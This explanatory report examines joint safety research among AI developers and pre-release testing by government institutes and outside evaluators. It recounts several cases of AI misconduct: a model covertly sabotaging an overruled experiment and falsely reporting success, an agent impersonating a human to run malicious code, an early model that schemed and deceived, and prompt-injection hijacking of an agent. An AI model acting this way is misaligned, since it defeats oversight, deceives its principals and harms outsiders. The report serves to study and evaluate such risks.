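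In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by swapping a data file for one full of zeros and reporting success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models tested never did in 200 runs combined. The researchers had refined the scenario by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. These figures therefore can't be used to rank the companies either, but they give Google a specific fault to look for. One-sided testing of this kind achieves most of what the 2025 exchange did, but the developer of the faulty model has no obligation to reply.

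### Joint papers and pooled money

Researchers at competing companies also write papers together. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose roughly 40 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper argues that developers can catch some bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, and that ordinary changes in training could destroy this opportunity. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the subject in January 2026. Its *Publications* page lists 18 briefs and five technical reports since October 2023.

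Later in 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from the same three companies and several universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, though the inventors of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. One company could have done this alone, but a joint result is harder for the others to dismiss as a competitor's marketing.

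The companies contribute some staff time to papers like these and money to pooled funds, the oldest of which is the Forum's AI Safety Fund. The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropies set it up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million for independent researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so the grants didn't give outsiders access to unreleased models.

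In December 2025 the Forum named 11 more grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which is building monitors that look for scheming in an agent's visible behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The Forum had asked for proposals about a year earlier, a long wait when models can become outdated in months. The delay may be partly because the organisation running the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

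The Alignment Project, led by AISI, is larger. It started in 2025, as Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had over £27 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The first round funded over 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and grantees can also get computing time and advice from AISI's researchers.

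The weak point of joint grant funding is continuity. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. Researchers deciding whether to leave a company for a university need to know that there will be another round.

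These sums are large by the standards of outside research but tiny for the companies. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by Business Today (2026), which puts OpenAI's contribution at $7.5 million. Adding the AI Safety Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which Google DeepMind also backs, brings the total to roughly $56 million over several years.

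Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The three funds together would have covered four days of that spending.

Most of the $5 billion went on capabilities, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and no frontier developer appears to publish its safety spending. But if OpenAI had spent even 5 per cent of the money on safety, the share that Gan assumes in his race model, that would have been $250 million in one year, more than four times what the pooled funds have raised in total. Pooled grants can still fund ideas that no company would try, but they don't yet pool much of the industry's effort. The gap will matter more if AI systems do much of the research, because progress will then depend on computing power that grants of this size can't buy.

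### What Sematech did to its members' budgets

A merger would also save money by ending duplicated work, and joint research might save some of that money too. The best-studied test of this is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* puts the government's contribution at $500 million over five years, which the members had to match, giving Sematech about $200 million a year.

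Irwin and Klenow's *High Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) compared the research spending of members and non-members of the consortium to test two possible effects of membership. Membership might commit companies to spend more on research that benefits everyone, which would justify the subsidy. Or it might let them share results and stop repeating each other's work, in which case they would spend less and have reason to pay for the consortium themselves. The paper found that members cut their overall research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the sharing explanation.

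The $300 million figure is less certain than it looks. Irwin and Klenow estimated the effect of membership on research spending as a share of sales, allowing for lasting differences between companies, company age and industry-wide changes in each year. A small change in that share amounts to a lot of money across 14 big companies. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment published by the US National Academies, describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. The companies also chose whether to join, so those that did may have been going to spend less anyway. It is safer to conclude only that members probably spent somewhat less on research.

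Even a reliable figure for the fall in spending would have two possible explanations. The 14 companies may have been testing the same machines separately, so that the consortium let them learn as much for less money. Or each member may have relied on the joint laboratory and the other members, and cut research that it should have kept up. Telling these apart would require measuring what the research produced, which is difficult because the industry's recovery in the 1990s had other causes too, including exchange rates. CSIS takes the first view and credits Sematech with cutting costs and helping to revive the American industry.

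If the estimate is right, total research spending fell. Members paid half of the consortium's $200 million budget, and their own spending fell by $300 million. The country therefore spent about $200 million less a year if the companies counted their dues as research, and $100 million less if they didn't. Such a saving benefits shareholders, but an AI safety fund exists to increase safety research, and its sponsors would be disappointed if each member contributed $10 million and cut $15 million from its own safety team.

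Duplication is also less wasteful in AI safety than in chip making, because a second way of testing a model often gives a different result, while a second test of the same chip-making machine adds little. In the 2025 cross-evaluation, o3 did well in Anthropic's main audit, but a different automated auditor, which chose its own scenarios, then found o3 no harder to misuse than the Claude models. If every company had relied on a single shared test suite, they would all have missed one of those results.

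A joint safety programme could guard against free-riding by requiring each member to keep its own safety spending above an agreed minimum and to publish enough for an auditor to check that it has done so. The minimum would also ease the antitrust concern that partners might drop their own research.

Sematech first planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but its members didn't want to show each other their best ones, so it turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The equivalent in the AI industry is the test environments that several developers buy from the same contractors. Better-isolated test environments would have helped at least four companies in the summer of 2026, and the companies could have paid for them without revealing anything about their models.

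### When safety research makes models stronger

Some people think joint safety research could do harm, because methods for controlling a model often make it more useful, which brings in money and speeds up the race. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a joint safety project between rivals. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which aimed to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair, a second model learned to predict those choices, and the system trained to earn high predicted scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time.

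OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and its success drew enormous investment into the industry. A technique from safety research clearly helped to start this boom, though nobody can say how much later it would have come otherwise.

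*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, measured the problem more broadly. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability into one capability score per model, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on tests used to measure safety. On many tests they did, including common tests of moral judgement and truthfulness, where the correlation with capability was about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). A company could therefore report progress on safety by training a bigger model. On other tests, such as some measures of social bias, capability made little difference. More capable models also knew more that would help someone make a weapon.

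Because of the correlation, truthfulness is hard to separate from capabilities with these tests, so a fund that rewarded higher scores might end up paying for ordinary product development. The correlation doesn't prove that working on truthfulness speeds up capabilities.

Newer evidence is mixed. In the 2025 cross-evaluation, OpenAI noted that reasoning models tended to do best on safety, and reasoning is also one of the main ways companies have made models more capable. But Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning on than with it off. In the 2026 sabotage scenario, covert sabotage was almost entirely confined to one of 12 models of broadly similar ability, which suggests that this behaviour depends on how a company trains its model and not just on how capable the model is. Research into what happens inside models looks more likely to spill over into capabilities. Goodfire,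 one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, will analyse models during training both to debug them and to check their alignment, and a training run with fewer bugs also produces a better product.

Christiano defended research on human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found similar techniques, and that holding them back would have hidden what existing models could do and made later progress more sudden. Models that no one could steer would hardly have been safer. This argument is persuasive for human feedback, which was simple and in demand, but it wouldn't justify a joint programme choosing its topics carelessly.

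A joint programme can reduce the risk by choosing topics that help developers catch a bad model without doing much to improve a good one. Examples include monitors for scheming, tests of dangerous abilities, and ways to contain a model that has gone wrong. A grant committee can ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would still pay for the project. If so, the company can pay for it, and the pooled money should go elsewhere.

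The danger is also greater for separate companies than for a merged laboratory. If a merged laboratory found a safety method that also had commercial value, it could use the method without speeding up its next release. Rival companies that learned of it would have to assume that the others would use it to go faster. This danger is in addition to risk compensation, because the method makes models more capable even if every company means to be careful.

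### Topics that rival states can share

The same problem is sharper between the United States and China, because each government fears that the other will use any gain in capability for military purposes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint work on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by sabotaging systems it gains access to. It concludes that two areas look suitable: methods for verifying what the other side is doing with AI, and shared protocols for doing safety work well.

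Verification research does well on all of these criteria. A method for confirming that a data centre isn't running a forbidden training run doesn't make anyone's model more capable, and both sides must trust the method before they can rely on an agreement, so both should ideally help to build it. American and Soviet scientists did similar joint work in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to show that it could check limits on the size of tests. The two governments later agreed on verification rules for a treaty that they had signed in 1974 but not ratified.

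Other topics are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to contain expert knowledge of how to make one, and a rival could learn from the results which models to steal. Two governments could still exchange advice on how to run such tests without sharing the questions themselves. Research on a model's internal workings requires access to the model.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people, including researchers from leading American companies and from universities and institutes in the United States and China. They grouped the open problems into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after release. They also identified areas of mutual interest, again including verification,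 where competitors gain by cooperating, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

The document does not commit anyone to spending anything, and researchers at a conference can agree more easily than governments can. It is useful because an official who wants to propose a joint project can cite a list that both Chinese and American scientists have accepted.

Scientists in different countries can study the same AI models without an agreement between their governments, because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. Lynch and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such an agreement. Chinese researchers could do the same with American models wherever they can get access to them, and either side could publish what it finds.

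Joint research mainly provides one of the six benefits of a merger, shared safety knowledge, and it does so better than the warning channel because published work reaches everyone. It adds some resources for safety work, though the pooled funds are a small fraction of what one developer spends in a year, and a badly designed programme could lead its members to cut their own research. It does little about racing, except where it lowers the safety tax. In the five-team race model, halving that tax would capture up to two thirds of a merger's benefit, but nobody has shown that joint research comes near to halving it. Joint research doesn't lengthen anyone's lead or reduce the number of models that could be stolen. It gives no one the authority to order a stop, although research on verification could make an agreement to stop easier to check.

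## Testing models through government institutes and outside evaluators

Companies that won't let a rival examine an unreleased model will often let a government do it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before release. So do a few private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. An outside tester can study every company's models without passing one company's secrets to another, so competitors can all benefit from its skills and equipment.

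### How a government test works

A test usually goes through seven steps:

1. The developer and the institute agree on access, which is voluntary in both countries. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements that those three companies made with CAISI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, which dated from 2024.
2. The developer supplies a version of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys AI companies, that testers of its o3 model got both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for launch. An early version gives testers more time, but the finished model may behave differently.
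3. They settle which safeguards to leave on. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Testers may also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.
4. The institute designs the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot answering a user's question. An agent also needs software tools and a realistic environment to work in.
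5. The institute reports its findings to the developer.
6. The developer decides whether to change anything.
7. The institute or the developer publishes some of the results. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 but has published detailed results for only some of them.

Keeping test scores private has a safety benefit as well as a commercial one. In models of AI races, companies that learn how close their rivals are may cut corners. An institute can warn one company about a danger without telling the others how strong that company's next model is.

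AISI's cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 shows that the fourth step can put outsiders at risk. The companies supplied versions that the public couldn't use, The Indian Express reported, and AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. It also tried to disguise its files as harmless, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The agent's attempts failed, and researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

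In early August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of a test that had revealed a new kind of behaviour but exposed outsiders to an attack, and it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs them. AISI was ready to resume most of the paused work at the start of October. OpenAI discussed the incident together with a misconfigured test at the contractor Irregular, and focused its response on making outside test environments more secure. A central testing institute needs security as good as the developers', and a pause there can delay tests of several companies' models at once.

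CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, had a better outcome. CAISI studied the product before its launch in July 2025 and attacked the released version afterwards. Its staff found two security flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report and described the episode publicly that September. AISI tested the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

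The two institutes don't always reach the same result. They tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, but each used its own hacking puzzles. On the American set of 40, o1 solved 45 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best older model. On the British puzzles for apprentice-level skills, o1 solved 36 per cent, against 46 per cent for the best older model. Depending on which results they saw, readers would have thought o1 either clearly better or worse at hacking than earlier models.

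### Losing access

Britain has no major AI developer, and in September 2026 it seemed to be losing access to American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' newest systems. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that Anthropic had let no organisation outside the United States use Mythos 5.1.

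In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name all of them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A joint testing arrangement between governments therefore depends on the continued consent of the government where the developers are based.

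The American side is hard to inspect. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers of the most capable models to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and that the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of hacking ability.

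The White House finished the detailed testing framework on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy then sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed very little. The government has reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but it could publish the conditions under which it would test a model and what a company should do after a bad result.

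CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after officials pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job, reportedly because they worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. CAISI's name may also have changed. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body.

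### The International Network and its joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024, and its main work has been studying why institutes get different results when they test the same model in different ways. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator.

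Members ran joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They learned from the early ones that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The July 2025 exercise was the largest and the first to test agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it in detail. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the others used software that CAISI had written.

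Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The two unnamed models tested as agents were Model A, a large one that its developer keeps private, and Model B, a smaller one that anyone can download. Each got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to a person who shared a name with other contacts.

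Human annotators judged whether the agent behaved safely. Model A passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. Model B averaged 23 per cent. Some pass rates reached about 99 per cent in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations. The models and topics were different, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents are harder to make safe.

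The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent that couldn't complete a harmless task for technical reasons was marked as failing, which happened in about 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Model B seemed harder to hijack in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thinks this was because it was worse at following the hidden instructions. If so, the model will become less safe in Farsi as it becomes more capable.

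Two other models also judged the agents' behaviour, because human annotation is slow. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, and both were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judged the request harmless. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Each tested model attempted each task only once per language, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

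Britain led the cybersecurity strand, in which AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two more models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 much harder ones. The models attempted each task ten times, and the testers then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

- The choice of puzzles affected success more than anything else did, including the choice of model.
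- Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mattered for one model. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's Intercode score by about 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited random choices.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), solved almost no extra tasks. Model E used up its limit in 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself.
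- Rewording the instructions or taking away one software tool made no significant difference.
- Repetition mattered a great deal. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts.
- Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

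The report's closing list of findings reverses the temperature result, attributing the decline to Model F. AISI's summary repeats this, although the charts and the statistical analysis both point to Model E. The error changes little, but an institute that based its own test setup on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

These results show that a score from one institute means little to another unless both know the settings, the number of attempts and the state of the test environment. A merged laboratory would have a single testing team and wouldn't need to negotiate these details, but it would have no second team to notice an error such as a faulty file name. The results don't establish whether a frontier model is safe. They come from two small strands, and of the four models tested as agents, only Model A was a private model of the kind the leading companies sell.

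In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, make results comparable and keep records. Some members have since answered open questions individually. Singapore wrote on testing whole systems instead of bare models. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible except details that would help an attacker. France advised testers with little time to ask first what decision their results could change.

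The Network plans more guidance on agents, but it does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. Its guidance is not binding, and its members do not jointly review new models before release.

### What developers do with the findings

France's advice to ask which decision a test could change is hard to apply to most outside tests, because the developer makes the decision and rarely says what would change it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published in November 2026, is the largest study of what happens after these tests.

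Researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer and might point to a real hazard under the companies' own safety policies, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have announced the response publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 per cent.

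The 86 per cent figure is based on what companies disclose. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or fixed it without naming the tester, counts as not having responded, so companies probably ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the findings. But outsiders usually can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so the public has to take the company's word for it. Governments did little more than companies. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

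Individual cases differ in what happened after outside testers found problems. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use it even internally. Anthropic concluded that the version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, corrected its training and released a later version that behaved much better in the company's own tests. In 2024 the American institute used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the built-in safeguards of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of its attempts. Anthropic had already released the model when the institute published this result, and kept it on sale.

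OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks in the company's own tests. Outside tests seem to work best when they find a specific fault that engineers can repair in days. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a government institute's finding stopped a major release.

An institute could learn more about its influence with little effort if its access agreement required the developer to reply in writing to each serious finding within a fixed time. The agreement could also let the institute publish how many findings remain open.

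### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests shortly before release are too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman pledged in September would have the same kind of access as employees, so they could catch such behaviour earlier.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, and it doesn't require the evaluator to have an employee's level of access. The December deadline for hiring auditors applies to this weaker promise.

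On 16 November OpenAI signed pilot agreements with four assessors, and presented them as support for its commitments under the Accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its monitoring would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run. The scope of a further study of monitoring is undecided |
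| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can also reward it for cheating. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors.

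Apollo's assignment is the most precise. It will test four claims that OpenAI has stated plainly enough that an assessor could refute them: that training did not reward models for undermining their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's access is much narrower than an employee's. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can see training code, data and intermediate versions, but only for models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and in many cases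 approves the assessors' own staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the rules for what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal limits what readers can check. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. These rules protect an honest assessor reasonably well when a company wants to suppress a result, but less well when the company never lets the assessor see the problem.

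METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how much time matters. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In October METR published a fuller proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's new assignment covers less than the proposal.

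Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, because they are brief, give no access to the company's internal chat, and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The last gap matters most for anyone funding an embedded programme. All four assessors will study models and tests, but none has the job of finding out whether managers overruled a warning.

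A dispute over dismissals has made the question of who may talk to assessors more pressing. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. All three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, led the joint paper on reading models' written reasoning. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), they believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors. All three researchers have since criticised the November agreements because they think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

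Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the dismissals without seeing what the researchers shared. Whether or not they were justified, employees now have reason to be cautious with assessors, and an assessor who can speak only to approved staff is unlikely to hear from employees with concerns. A better agreement would protect any employee who answers an assessor's questions or contacts an assessor unprompted, and would state in advance what employees may not disclose.

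### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. CNBC reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, sees money as the underlying problem because evaluators need a workable business model. The field is small, and most evaluators are non-profits. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy avoids dependence on fees, but companies could still put pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw access.

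Goodfire, by contrast, is a commercial company whose software OpenAI will use to debug its training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, though he notes a report that Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. Debugging may well make models safer, but a supplier's public findings are less useful as an independent check.

Company-paid audits can work, as they do for financial statements, but accountants follow detailed standards, answer to a regulator and risk losing their licence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside checks on AI are less rigorous than those on financial statements, consumer products or food supply chains, and that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether a leading developer's safety claims are true. Without common rules, a developer can turn down a demanding evaluator and hire a more lenient one.

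Evaluators could resist this by agreeing on terms together. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a letter from their industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, but no company has to accept those conditions. A common fund would work better. Every frontier developer would pay into it in proportion to its revenue or training spending, and an independent board would choose each company's evaluator. The planned Standards Authority could run such a fund if its founders gave up the right to choose their own assessors.

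### Testing without power to block a release

A tester that can't block a release can still find faults the company missed, early enough for engineers to fix them, and can show a government that a danger is real. But it can't demand a model that the developer withholds, delay a launch until it has finished testing, or insist on testing the repaired version.

Even a tester with full access can't certify that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A tester who sees a model break into a system knows that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or another attempt, as Model F's uneven results on Intercode illustrate. Agents make testing harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University,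 called the situation "a mess" and told NPR that each step from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together adds new sources of variation.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that voluntary testing wrongly puts the burden of proof on the public, because companies can carry on until somebody proves a particular system dangerous. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, must show that a drug is safe before selling it. The criticism describes the present system fairly, but shifting the burden to companies would require knowing what counts as adequate proof. The International Network's results suggest that testers couldn't yet set a fair pass mark for agents, and the work of these institutes is the most likely way to get one. However, governments may treat voluntary tests as enough and never require companies to prove that their systems are safe.

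In October, AISI stated that it did not want to impose requirements on developers and preferred to contribute to common standards. The companies' own guidance, from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessments as an addition to internal ones "where appropriate", so it too leaves each company to decide when to use them.

Legislation is slowly starting to change this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent, if any, to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires a model to pass an outside test before release. California's newer proposal for independent monitors inside laboratories would go further.

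States can also act after something goes wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents that an assessor relying on voluntary access would never see, though only long after the event.

The European Union has gone further. Its code of practice for the most capable models commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. From August 2026, the AI Act is due to let the European Commission demand access to a model, test it, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission would probably withdraw a model only in an extreme case, but the power to do so gives a European tester's warning more weight than a British one's.

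Australia's November plan would make outside evaluation compulsory for every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. The new regulator would enforce this, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the expertise. There is no draft law yet, and Piper Alderman lists questions the government has yet to settle, including which companies count as frontier developers, when the rules would start, what an evaluation would involve and how to protect trade secrets.

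None of the announced duties requires a model to pass its evaluation, so the regulator might be able to punish a company for refusing a test but not for failing one. Australia is a small market, and a developer could respond by releasing its models there late or not at all. The White House's intervention over British testing suggests that Washington might also object if a foreign institute demanded unreleased American models. Compulsory evaluation would be much harder to avoid if several members of the International Network adopted it together and accepted one another's results. A company could then satisfy all of them with one test, and would lose many markets by refusing.

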